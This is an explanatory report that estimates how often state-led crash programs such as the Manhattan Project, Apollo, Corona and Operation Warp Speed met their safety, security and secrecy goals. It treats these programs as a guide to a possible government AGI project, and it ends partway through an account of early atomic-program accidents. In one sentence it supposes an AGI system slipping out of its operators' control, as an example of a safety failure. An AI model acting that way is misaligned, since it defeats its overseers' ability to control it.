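# How Often State-Led Technology Crash Programs Met Their Safety, Security and Secrecy Goals

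## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Private companies do most of the work towards it today, but some people propose that a government run or direct the effort. They often cite two American precedents: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon. Both programs achieved their main technical goals, but that doesn't tell us whether they also kept people safe, kept the technology from rivals and kept their secrets. How likely would a government-run AGI project be to meet such goals, and do past programs give any basis for an answer?

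Nobody seems to have published a count of how often state-led technology crash programs met their safety, security and secrecy goals. The tally of ten programs below is therefore original, and readers may dispute its verdicts. It rests on a few definitions and on a method of forecasting from past cases that psychologists developed in the 1970s and transport planners adopted in the 2000s.

### Crash programs and their goals

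A crash program is an effort to develop a technology on a short deadline, with unusually high funding and priority. It is state-led if a government starts it, sets the goal, pays most of the cost and makes the main decisions, even if contractors do nearly all the hands-on work. A company's own crash program, funded by its investors, is not state-led, whatever the company's ties to officials.

The technical goal is the thing the government created the program to build or do, such as a bomb or a Moon landing. The other three goals need more care:

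- The safety goal is to avoid accidental harm to workers, users and the public.
- The security goal is to keep the technology from theft or sabotage by rivals.
- The secrecy goal is to keep the program's existence, purpose or progress from people not cleared to know.

Safety here covers only accidental harm. The deaths at Hiroshima were the purpose of the bomb, so they do not count against the Manhattan Project's safety goal, but a fatal radiation accident in one of its laboratories does. In an AGI project, a system slipping out of its operators' control would be a safety failure. The theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy) by a rival would be a security failure, and a newspaper story revealing a hidden project would be a secrecy failure. Security and secrecy overlap, since a spy who copies a design usually breaches both. But a publicly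 known program can still guard its designs, and a foreign intelligence service may know about a program that is hidden from the public.

A program can reach its technical goal and miss another, such as secrecy. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) recounts that the Manhattan Project produced the first atomic bomb. Soviet spies inside the project passed on details of the design before the war ended.

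### The outside view

A forecaster can predict how a new project will turn out by studying the project itself or by looking at how similar projects turned out. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) drew this distinction in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. They called information about the case at hand singular, and information about the outcomes of similar cases distributional, or base-rate data. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky held that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and they called the neglect of distributional information "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction".

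Part of their explanation is that people have poor intuitions about how small chances add up. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather stays good. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. The same is true of leaks. If 10,000 people know a secret and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of giving it away, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000), even though a security officer who vetted each person would find nobody to worry about.

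The remedy was what Kahneman and Tversky called an external approach, in which the forecaster asks how long such projects usually take and leaves aside the particular ways this one might go wrong. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) uses the label "inside view" for the opposite habit, and "outside view" became the matching term for the external approach. *inside outside view*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, notes that the meaning of "outside view" has since broadened. The useful sense here is the narrow one, forecasting from how similar cases turned out before looking at the details of the case in hand. The set of similar cases is the reference class, and the base rate is the share of them in which the outcome occurred.

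Kahneman's own example, retold in Flyvbjerg (2006), *From Nobel Prize to project management*, is a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' written estimates of how long they would need ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He also rated the present team as slightly below average. This knowledge gave a better forecast, but he had not thought to use it when he wrote down his own estimate. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

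A forecaster can use the class average and still take account of the details of the case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed five steps: choose a reference class, assess the distribution of its outcomes, make an intuitive estimate for the case, judge how well such estimates predict, and then move the estimate towards the class average. The forecast is *m* + *r*(*e* − *m*), where *m* is the class average, *e* is the intuitive estimate and *r* is how well such estimates predict, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose novels of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. If editors' estimates predict sales poorly (*r* = 0.25, say), the forecast is 6,000. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically.

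Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, turned the idea into a planning tool called reference class forecasting. The planner first identifies a class of similar past projects, "broad enough to be statistically meaningful, but narrow enough to be truly comparable". The planner then uses reliable records to build a probability distribution of their outcomes, and finally places the new project in that distribution. The first practical use was for a tram line in Edinburgh, and in 2004 the British transport department and Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects. Ellis (2026), in *Enhancing Decision Accuracy in DoD Acquisition*, cites a finding that British budget overruns fell from 38 to 5 percent once the government required the method. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other reforms may explain some of the drop. According to Ellis, the US Defense Department has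 made little use of the method, mainly because its analysts struggle to find comparable cases among many unstructured records.

Kahneman and Tversky suggested that changing the unit of comparison can get around that difficulty and create a usable class. Development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost, but easier to compare by the percentage by which they overran their budgets, because overruns reflect how realistic the planning was. A tally of crash programs is possible for the same reason. A bomb and a vaccine have almost nothing in common as engineering, but both programs can be judged by whether they met their safety goals.

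### How often large projects hit their targets

The best-known base rates for big undertakings are Flyvbjerg's, which cover cost, schedule and benefits. In 2014 he estimated that about one in ten megaprojects (roughly, those costing a billion dollars or more) finishes on budget, the same share finishes on schedule, and the same share delivers the promised benefits. He multiplied these rates to conclude that about one in a thousand succeeds on all three. That is valid only if the three outcomes are independent, and they probably are not, because he reports in the same paper that delays increase costs.

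Flyvbjerg's Oxford colleague Alexander Budzier gives later figures, based on a count of projects, in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026). About 50 percent of projects come in on budget or better, 8 percent on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent on budget, on time and with the promised benefits. Dan Gardner, who wrote a 2023 book with Flyvbjerg, gives nearly identical numbers in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). The earlier estimate of one in ten on budget covers only megaprojects, while the later count covers projects in every sector, so the two are compatible.

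The database doesn't record accidents, thefts or leaks, so its figures can't serve as base rates for safety, security or secrecy. A tunnel that opened on time, on budget and with the traffic its promoters forecast would count among the 0.5 percent even if workers had died digging it. For these goals too, however, the share of programs that meet several together can never exceed the share that meets the hardest one, and it may be far smaller.

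There is some reason to think that the inside view distorts judgements of safety as well as budgets. *The Uniqueness Trap*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, cites the physicist Richard Feynman's finding on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven, which was that NASA's managers had looked at flight risk so narrowly that the agency wildly underestimated the chance of an explosion.

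A success rate also leaves out how bad the failures are. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, studied cost overruns in 11,011 projects of 23 types and fitted a Pareto distribution to the upper tail. In such a distribution, the chance of an overrun larger than *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α, and the average is finite only if α is above 1. For 19 of the types taken together (all but solar power, wind power, transmission lines and pipelines), they estimated α at 0.97. On that estimate, the average never stabilizes as more projects are added, because eventually one has an overrun large enough to shift it. Giving each program a yes-or-no verdict, such as "met its safety goal", avoids this problem because the share of successes always lies between 0 and 1. But a program with one serious injury and a program with a thousand deaths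 can then get the same verdict.

### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and the classes have different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. According to Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one class than in the other. They use an example from other philosophers, in which some of the people at a rodeo failed to pay. The share who failed to pay was 99 percent for the whole crowd, 10 percent for former boy scouts and 33 percent for Canadians. Alfred, who was at the rodeo, is a Canadian former boy scout, so the chance that he failed to pay is 10 percent or 33 percent, depending on which class is used.

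An old rule, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to forecast from the narrowest class with reliable data. For Alfred that would be Canadian former boy scouts, and the rule fails if there are no others to observe. An AGI project presents the same problem, because no state-led AGI project has been completed and every available class is broader. A forecaster could class it as a weapons program, since military advantage is a likely motive, as a software project, since the product is a computer program, or as a civil megaproject, since it would need huge data centers and the power to run them. Cost data from Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou indicate how much the expected cost overrun depends on this choice. Overruns are in real terms, measured from the final decision to invest, and rail stands in for civil megaprojects.

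| An AGI project seen as | Class in the data | Projects | Mean cost overrun | Share of projects more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weapons program | Defense | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| A software project | IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| A civil megaproject | Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |

Classing a project as software gives it the worst average overrun but the best odds of avoiding a large one, while classing it as rail does the reverse. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues fitted whole distributions, found that the extreme tail dominates, and judged IT riskier than all 22 other project types. So even the ranking of the classes depends on which measure the forecaster chooses.

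Roth and Tolbert point out that a finite body of data offers no general way to single out one reference class as correct, so more data would not settle the choice. They find a partial solution for people who make many predictions at once. If two models of hospital readmission disagree about thousands of patients, the patients' outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong, and its makers can correct it. A forecast about the first AGI project is a single forecast, with no such group to check it against. Calling the number a personal degree of belief instead of a frequency does not help either. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that subjectivist accounts of probability have their own version of the problem, as do the classical, logical and propensity accounts.

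In practice, choosing a reference class is a matter of judgement, which Flyvbjerg, Massimo Garbuio and Dan Lovallo say "involves both art and science" in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). Kahneman and Tversky observed that a wide class gives a firmer estimate of the distribution, but its members may be too unlike one another to be a good guide to the new case, while a narrow class is a more natural comparison but has fewer cases.

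Opinions differ on how broad a reference class can be before it stops being informative, and they differ most over new technology. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are "essentially unique", and gave the example of predicting when a cure for leukemia would be found. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) rules out the method for nuclear plants whose designs differ radically from their predecessors. Engineers use it anyway to estimate the cost of fusion power plants, which nobody has yet built commercially. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) concedes that risk patterns may not transfer between fields, but defends the practice as the only pragmatic way to correct early optimism empirically.

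*The Uniqueness Trap* goes further and argues that no project is unique. Its evidence is a survey of managers on 219 IT projects, who rated on a ten-point scale how unique and hard to compare with others their project was. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. All 59 projects that scored seven or higher turned out to have a close precedent in the same organization or industry. Five of them, for example, were bank projects to comply with regulations that other banks were complying with at the same time. This is good evidence that managers overrate novelty, but weaker evidence about projects that really are new, because the sample seems to have contained none.

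The same article describes a case that is a better test. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to know what it would cost to decommission the country's nuclear plants, and no country had yet carried out such a program. He proposed using Flyvbjerg's overrun figures for roads, bridges, tunnels and rail as a minimum, because he assumed nuclear work would overrun by more. The 2026 data include 16 nuclear decommissioning projects, with a mean overrun of 34 percent, compared with 15 percent for roads, 26 for bridges, 36 for tunnels and 39 for rail. The figures he borrowed therefore gave him a roughly correct estimate, which he could not have got by treating the job as unique. His assumption seemed obvious, and he had no data to check it, but nuclear decommissioning overran by more than only roads and bridges, and by slightly less than tunnels and rail.

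## Which programs to count and how to score them

The rule for including programs has to come before the scoring, because otherwise anyone who dislikes a result can drop the case that produced it. A program counts if it meets two conditions. First, it was a state-led crash program, meaning that a state set the goal, a deadline or an emergency compressed the work, and funding or priority was exceptional. Second, its product was new or nobody had made it that fast before.

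The deadline condition best separates crash programs from other large public projects. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) also treats urgency as the distinguishing feature of research in a crisis, since losses can spiral if nobody contains the problem quickly. The last condition includes an "or" to cover vaccines. Influenza vaccine was a routine product by 1976, but the United States had never tried to make and give enough for its whole population within months.

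### The core list

Ten programs make up the core list. Costs are in the money of the time.

| Program | Dates | Sponsor | Technical goal | Cost or scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | US Army | Build an atomic bomb | $2.2 billion; 0.4% of GDP at peak |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1943–49 | Soviet government | Build an atomic bomb | No reliable total |
| British atomic bomb | 1947–52 | British Ministry of Supply | Build an atomic bomb | Over £100 million |
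| Corona | 1958–72 | CIA and US Air Force | Photograph the Soviet Union from orbit | 145 missions |
| Apollo | 1960–73 | NASA | Land people on the Moon and bring them back | $19.4 billion; 0.4% of GDP at peak |
| Soviet crewed lunar program | 1964–74 | Soviet government | Land a cosmonaut on the Moon | No reliable total |
| Swine flu vaccination | 1976 | US health department | Vaccinate the US population | About $135 million |
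| Synthetic fuels | 1980–86 | US Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Make substitutes for oil and gas on a commercial scale | About $3 billion |
| Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) | 1983–93 | US Defense Department | Defend against nuclear missiles | $30.4 billion |
| Operation Warp Speed | 2020–21 | US health and defense departments | Produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine | At least $20 billion |

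Corona, the first satellite to take reconnaissance photographs, easily fits the rule. President Eisenhower's advisers thought the Air Force's satellite project was too slow, so in December 1957 they agreed to split off part of it as a separate "crash" effort, according to *CORONA*, a history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. Eisenhower approved the separate effort two months later.

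Other programs fit less well. The Soviet bomb program began in February 1943 with about twenty physicists and sped up only in 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum, so it was hardly a crash program for its first two years. Britain faced no wartime emergency when it decided to build a bomb, but it clearly gave the project priority. According to the History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022), ministers committed to the bomb on 8 January 1947 although the country could not afford it, and the ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting.

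SDI, the American missile defense program that critics called "Star Wars", fits the urgency criterion least well. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes a plan set in 1983 to decide in the early 1990s whether to develop defenses at all. The synthetic fuels program is a borderline case of a state-led program, because private companies were to build and run the plants. It still counts because the government set the production targets and supplied money for projects that industry would not back alone. A reader who prefers a stricter rule could exclude both, leaving eight programs.

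The cost figures are less precise than they look. The British figure comes from Winston Churchill, who told the House of Commons that well over £100 million had been spent without Parliament's knowledge (Hansard, the official record, 1952). The UK Defence Journal puts the program at roughly 11 percent of the Ministry of Supply's budget between 1946 and 1952. For Warp Speed, GAO's *The Funding* (2021) reports about $13 billion in awards to six vaccine companies by the end of 2020, and at least $20 billion for vaccines by mid-March 2021. Rappler reported that a later draft by a government watchdog put the total above $30 billion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed such spending, produced the synthetic fuels figure, which is an estimate of wasted federal money.

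Not all ten programs had very high spending. SDI spent $30.4 billion over nine fiscal years, an average of about $3.4 billion a year, which was less than 0.1 percent of US GDP. The swine flu program cost less than 0.01 percent of GDP in its single year. It qualifies because the president asked for a vaccine for everyone before the next winter, and the government treated the request as urgent.

### What made the programs comparable

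For the Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, compared the two famous programs with the energy research that the United States began funding heavily after the oil embargo of 1973. Some policymakers wanted a new effort on energy and cited the bomb and the Moon landing as models. Stine used four criteria: funding, the perceived threat, the clarity of the goal and the customer for the technology. The funding figures, in 2008 dollars, were these:

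| | Total | Fiscal years | Yearly average | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1975–80 | $40 billion | 6 | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

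Total spending is a poor guide to which efforts were crash programs. Energy research cost more than Apollo overall, but at its peak it took a quarter of Apollo's share of the economy. The core list therefore includes the synthetic fuels program, which had a deadline, and leaves out the 35 years of energy research around it. Even Apollo, a well-studied program, has no single agreed cost. NASA has published both $19.4 billion and $25.4 billion. Stine suggests the figures probably differ because analysts disagree about whether to count the early studies and the later missions that reused Apollo hardware.

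Stine found that fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project and fear of Soviet dominance in space drove Apollo. The threat behind energy research was mostly economic, although President Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war". The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single goal that was clearly either met or not. Energy research had at least three goals that could conflict: diverse energy sources, commercial viability and environmental protection. The government was also the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas private buyers would decide whether a new fuel succeeded.

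The core programs differ on the customer criterion. In seven of them (the three bombs, Corona, the two Moon programs and SDI), only the government was to use the product. In the two vaccine programs, the government bought the doses, but members of the public decided whether to take them. Synthetic fuels had to compete with oil on the market, and falling energy prices helped to end the program in 1986. The customer also matters for safety, because a sponsor that is its own customer and answers to nobody for pollution can set itself a safety goal that is easy to meet. Stine remarks that the Manhattan Project and Apollo aimed at technologies for government use "with little concern about their environmental impact".

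Stine compares money and circumstances but does not judge how programs did on accidents, theft or leaks. The closest model for making such judgments is *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991), which gives detailed case histories of six American programs meant to produce commercial technology: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor (a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it burns), solar cells and synthetic fuels. The book examines how well each program did and how far economic conditions and political incentives explain the result.

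Linda Cohen summed up the verdicts in an interview with Michaud (*Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*), saying that only the satellites were worth their cost. She counted solar cells as a technical success, although no large industry had yet followed, and called the other four programs failures. In her view, a program failed if the government continued it after the evidence turned against it, not merely because it never paid off commercially.

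Her main example was the breeder reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. Its planners had assumed that demand for electricity would keep growing fast, that uranium was scarce and that the ordinary reactor industry would keep booming. By 1975 all three assumptions had proved wrong, but the government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years and cut research on breeders to pay for its rising cost. Members of Congress had a reason to protect the project because its subcontracts were spread across the country, which is why the title refers to a "pork barrel".

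Cohen's standard applies to decisions, while the tally's applies to outcomes. Judging decisions is fairer to officials who had bad luck, but it requires a view on what they should have concluded and when. Outcomes are easier to check, and a forecaster needs to know how often things went wrong, whoever was to blame, but scoring outcomes means a program can do well by luck. The tally does follow the study in applying one definition of failure to very different technologies.

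Synthetic fuels is the only program in both the book and the core list. The book's other five programs lacked a hard deadline, though the shuttle is arguable because Cohen thought the government had probably moved too fast on it. Such verdicts may also go out of date. ITIF's *Across the “Second Valley of Death”* (2017), a study of newer American energy demonstration projects, concluded that failed projects are not inevitably kept alive for their local benefits, though this remains a real possibility for large ones.

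### Programs missing from the list

People remember successes better than failures, and they remember the successes selectively. Wellerstein (2013) noticed in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that somebody called for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for anything from cancer to nutritional supplements. The phrase was rare during the Cold War and spread after the Soviet Union fell. By then, people making the comparison no longer mentioned awkward facts such as the Soviet spies and the cost of about $2 billion, five times what the science administrator Vannevar Bush had told President Roosevelt to expect.

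Gross and Sampat similarly complain that later writers usually invoke only the bomb. The Manhattan Project grew out of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime agency under Bush that signed more than 2,500 contracts and ran dozens of programs. Its work on radar, penicillin and malaria drugs would probably meet the inclusion rule too, so the core list is a sample of crash programs and far from complete. The sample also isn't random, because anyone drawing up such a list already knows roughly how the programs turned out.

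Secret programs that failed are even harder to count. Corona came close to being one. The public knew it as Discoverer, an Air Force satellite program, according to the CIA's *CORONA* (2015). Twelve missions failed, and a thirteenth worked but carried no film. If Eisenhower had canceled the program then, its files might have stayed closed, and the public record might have contained only a series of failed launches. Instead, Corona took pictures until 1972. President Clinton declassified it in 1995, 37 years after its approval.

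Missing programs bias the measured success rate differently for each goal. If the hidden programs are mostly failures, the known cases make the technical success rate look too high. They make the secrecy rate look too low, because a program that no outsider has heard of has kept its secret. For example, if five of ten known programs stayed hidden as intended and another five remain hidden today, the known rate is 50 percent but the true rate is 67 percent (10 of 15). For safety, the direction of the bias is unclear, because a bad accident can expose a secret program, but a state can also conceal the accident along with the program.

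Seven of the ten programs are American, partly because American programs are better documented. Auditors, congressional hearings and later declassification have made their faults easier to find. A lack of reported accidents is weaker evidence of safety in a closed state than in an open one.

The ten programs are also not independent. British scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project went home to build Britain's bomb, and among them was Klaus Fuchs, who was passing secrets to Moscow. The first Soviet bomb was based on ideas obtained by espionage, according to Scientific Russia's *29 августа 1949 года испытали советскую ядерную бомбу* ("The Soviet nuclear bomb was tested on 29 August 1949"). One spy can therefore lower the scores of two programs, so these ten provide less evidence than ten unrelated programs would.

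Three kinds of omission deserve a mention because a different author might well have included them.

- **The German V-2 rocket.** The army's wartime missile program was urgent, lavishly funded and new. British intelligence found its main test site, and bombers attacked it in August 1943, so including it would probably lower the secrecy rate. It would also expose a limit of the safety definition. Thousands of concentration camp prisoners died building the rockets, but mostly from deliberate brutality, which a count of accidental harm leaves out.
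- **American synthetic rubber.** After Japan seized the plantations of Southeast Asia, the US government paid for a new industry within a few years. The program was largely public, so it would add little on secrecy, but it would add an industrial safety record to a list heavy with weapons and spacecraft.
- **China's bomb and satellite programs.** These would make the list less American. The US secretary of state predicted China's first nuclear test in public about two weeks before it took place in October 1964, which would count against secrecy. The safety record is much harder to establish from outside.

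With so few cases, adding any program noticeably changes the success rate. If three of six programs had met a goal, adding a seventh would lower the rate from 50 to 43 percent if it had failed, or raise it to 57 percent if it had succeeded.

### Five verdicts

Each program gets a separate verdict on safety, security and secrecy.

| Verdict | When it applies | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The program had the goal, and no serious harm or loss of the kind it meant to prevent occurred | Success |
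| Partly met | The program prevented some of the harm or loss, or prevented it only for part of the time | Success in the lenient rate only |
| Not met | Serious harm or loss of that kind occurred | Failure |
| Never tested | The program ended before the goal faced a real test | Left out |
| Not set | The program had no such goal | Left out |

If *m* programs met a goal, *p* partly met it and *n* did not meet it, the strict success rate is *m*/(*m* + *p* + *n*) and the lenient rate is (*m* + *p*)/(*m* + *p* + *n*). Reporting both rates avoids having to decide how much a partly met goal should count.

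The denominator excludes scores of "never tested" and "not set" because neither shows whether a program could have met the goal. A program that publishes its plans has no secrecy goal to meet or miss. A weapon that was never built could not have gone off by accident, so its lack of accidents is not evidence of how safe the finished weapon would have been.

Counting programs as successes when they never set the goal or never faced a test can raise the success rate a great deal. In an imaginary set of ten programs, two met a goal, one partly met it, three did not, two never faced a test and two never set the goal. The strict rate is 2 of the 6 tested programs, or 33 percent. Counting every program without a recorded failure as a success gives 6 of 10, or 60 percent. Adding *k* false successes to *s* real ones among *n* tested programs changes the rate from *s*/*n* to (*s* + *k*)/(*n* + *k*),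 which is higher whenever at least one tested program fell short. Even if all six tested programs had failed, counting the other four as successes would give a rate of 40 percent.

Leaving out the programs that never faced a test assumes that they would have done about as well as the others. That may be wrong, because governments may tend to cancel programs that are in trouble. A forecaster can put limits on the error. In the imaginary set of ten programs, the strict rate would be 25 percent if both untested programs had failed (2 of 8) and 50 percent if both had succeeded (4 of 8). Programs that never set the goal need no such adjustment.

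The verdict "not set" could also let a program that ignored safety altogether escape a bad score. A goal therefore counts as set if the people in charge wrote it down, made rules to serve it or spent money on it, even if they ranked it far below speed. Each goal gets its own verdict, so a canceled program can still be scored on safety, since its workers may have handled dangerous materials for years before the money stopped.

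### Goals as stated at the time

This report scores each program first against the goals its sponsors stated or plainly intended at the time. If a later standard would change the verdict, a note gives the later verdict. Standards for radiation, medical consent and pollution have all tightened since the 1940s, so a tally that used only today's standards would partly measure how much the standards changed.

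Britain's first atomic test, on 3 October 1952, shows how far the safety standards of the day can differ from modern ones. Churchill told Parliament that the team had waited for southerly winds to keep radioactive particles off the Australian mainland, and that the explosion had caused no casualties among the expedition's personnel. The test therefore had a safety goal, and he reported success by the standards of the day. In the same statement he praised two naval officers who had flown helicopters over the heavily contaminated lagoon very soon after the blast to collect water samples. A modern regulator would want to know what dose they received and whether they fell ill decades later.

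Sponsors also change their goals midway. President Reagan launched SDI to investigate making nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and President Bush narrowed its mission in 1991 to protection against limited strikes. That change was easier to justify than most, because the Soviet Union, whose massed missiles SDI was meant to stop, was breaking up. We still score every program against its original goal and record any change in the note, because otherwise a program could improve its score by lowering its goal.

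A verdict can also depend on when it is made. Warp Speed's goal was 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. In February 2021, GAO (2021) reported that regulators had authorized two vaccines but that the program had not yet reached its production target. The words "safe and effective" set the program's safety goal, but a vaccine's rarer side effects may appear only after millions of people have received it. Safety verdicts therefore count harm discovered later, if it is the kind the program set out to avoid.

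Governments eventually publish many of their secrets on purpose, so we score secrecy only for the period in which the state still wanted the secret kept. Clinton's release of the Corona files therefore doesn't count as a failure of secrecy, though a leak in the 1960s would have.

Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in how the programs are judged. Gross and Sampat warn that the wartime administrators whose memoirs they used had policy aims. The same caution applies to a general describing his security system or an agency writing its own history. Where accounts conflict, this report gives more weight to auditors, courts and the archives of rival states.

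## Accidents and exposures in the first atomic bomb programs

The American, Soviet and British bomb programs all set rules to limit radiation exposure, so all three had a safety goal. They put their workers and people living near the plants and test sites at risk. For a time, physicists also had to consider whether a bomb could set off a reaction in the atmosphere that would kill everybody.

The rem is a unit of radiation dose. A single dose of roughly 400 rem kills about half of the people who receive it if they are not treated, and international guidelines now limit radiation workers to an average of 2 rem a year. The curie is a unit of radioactivity, used here to measure how much radioactive material a plant releases.

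### Workers on the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, commissioned a classified history of it in late 1944. The index in The Black Vault's *Manhattan District History, Written Circa Late 1940s* lists one volume on the medical program and another on the safety program. The project's doctors adopted a prewar limit of about 0.1 rem a day for radiation from outside the body. That allowed around 30 rem over a working year, 15 times today's guideline. In 1945 they cut the limit on plutonium in a worker's body from five micrograms to one.

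The Manhattan Project had a good safety record by the standards of ordinary industry. The Army counted 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945, a rate about 62 percent below that of private industry, and the National Safety Council gave the project an award. Most of the workforce was building or running large plants, so these figures mainly measure falls, burns and machinery accidents. They are almost no guide to cancers, which take years to appear. The count stopped two months before the first of the project's two fatal radiation accidents, although two more deaths would hardly have changed the rate.

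### Two deaths at Los Alamos

A lump of plutonium sustains a chain reaction only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. In a small sphere, too many neutrons escape through the surface for this to happen. Physicists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, surrounded such a sphere with material that reflected neutrons back into it, and measured how much material was needed to make the sphere critical, or able to sustain the reaction. Just past that point, the reaction grows slowly because it depends on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the reflector returns enough neutrons for the reaction to grow without the late ones, the assembly is "prompt critical", and its power multiplies too fast for anyone to respond.

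The physicists stood next to the sphere and added the reflector by hand. *What Has Happened to the Survivors of the Early Los Alamos Nuclear Accidents?* (Hempelmann, Lushbaugh and Voelz, 1979) explains that no reliable remote control existed, and that the scientists feared a faulty mechanism could cause a small nuclear explosion. Careful operators carried out hundreds of these tests with very little exposure. If there were 500 tests, the two fatal accidents mean a risk of about 1 in 250 per test, which is low enough that an operator who had never had an accident could underestimate it.

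On the evening of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking 4.4-kilogram tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere. He had scheduled the test for the next morning but started early, with only a security guard in the room. As he moved the last brick into position, he saw from his neutron counters that it would take the assembly past critical. He pulled back, but the brick slipped from his hand onto the center of the pile, and the air glowed blue. Daghlian knocked the brick away and took the stack apart, but he had received about 510 rem and died on 15 September. The guard, three or four meters away, received about 50 rem and died of leukemia 33 years later.

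On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin improvised a demonstration with the same sphere while six other people were in the room. He was about to leave for the bomb tests at Bikini and wanted to train his successor. This time the reflector was a pair of beryllium shells. Slotin removed the spacers that kept the shells safely apart, held the upper one with his thumb through a hole in the top, and propped up its edge with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the shell dropped into place. Slotin threw it to the floor, but he had already received about 2,100 rem, and he died nine days later. The others received between 37 and 360 rem.

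Hempelmann and colleagues followed six of the eight survivors of the two accidents for a decade or more. Four had died by 1979, two of acute myelogenous leukemia. The leukemia deaths are suggestive, but six people are too few to estimate a cancer rate. Hempelmann had led the laboratory's health group during the war, so he had a stake in the findings.

Wartime urgency doesn't fully explain the deaths of Daghlian and Slotin. Japan had announced its surrender before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin's came nine months later. Neither man needed to run his test when he did. Managers did not introduce effective controls after the first death, and Los Alamos switched to remote operation only after the second.

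Later accidents show how much remote operation reduced radiation doses. In February 1951, a remotely operated assembly at Los Alamos produced about ten times as many fissions as Daghlian's, and nobody received a dose. In April 1953, a Soviet operator at Sarov, working alone against the rules, fitted 5-millimeter stops instead of 10-millimeter ones and partly melted a plutonium core. This accident produced about as many fissions as Daghlian's, but the operator was in another room. He and his supervisor each received less than 2 rem when they went in to look at the damage.

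### Hanford, Trinity and the injected patients

Plutonium for the project came from reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Workers dissolved the used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which released radioactive iodine through the chimneys. Half of the remaining iodine decays every eight days, so the simplest precaution was to let the fuel cool before processing it. After 40 days about 3 percent of the iodine is left, and after 80 days about 0.1 percent. In 1945 Los Alamos wanted plutonium quickly, and Hanford often processed fuel that had cooled for less than two months. The plant released roughly 700,000 curies of iodine between 1944 and 1951, most of it in 1945.

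The iodine released at Hanford settled on pasture and reached people through milk, and children's thyroid glands were most at risk. The government did not publish the details until 1986. A federally funded study of about 3,400 people who had grown up nearby reported in 2002 that those with higher estimated doses did not have more thyroid disease. Many residents disputed the finding, and estimating the doses half a century later was difficult. The harm from the early releases therefore remains uncertain, but the neighbors bore a risk that waiting longer to process the fuel would have nearly removed.

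The first bomb test, called Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The bomb stood on a tower only 30 meters high, so the explosion sucked up soil that later fell as radioactive dust. Groves had sent out radiation monitors and had soldiers with trucks ready to evacuate people, but the Army had not warned residents because it wanted to keep the test secret. Groves was anxious to have a result before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam, so the test went ahead after a night of thunderstorms.

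The monitors found dangerous levels of radiation in a canyon about 20 miles away, and later discovered a family living nearby. The Army did not evacuate anyone. Five days after the test, the project's chief doctor, Stafford Warren, advised Groves to hold any similar test at a site with no people within 150 miles. Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020 that the fallout had caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid, but the doses they used are very uncertain.

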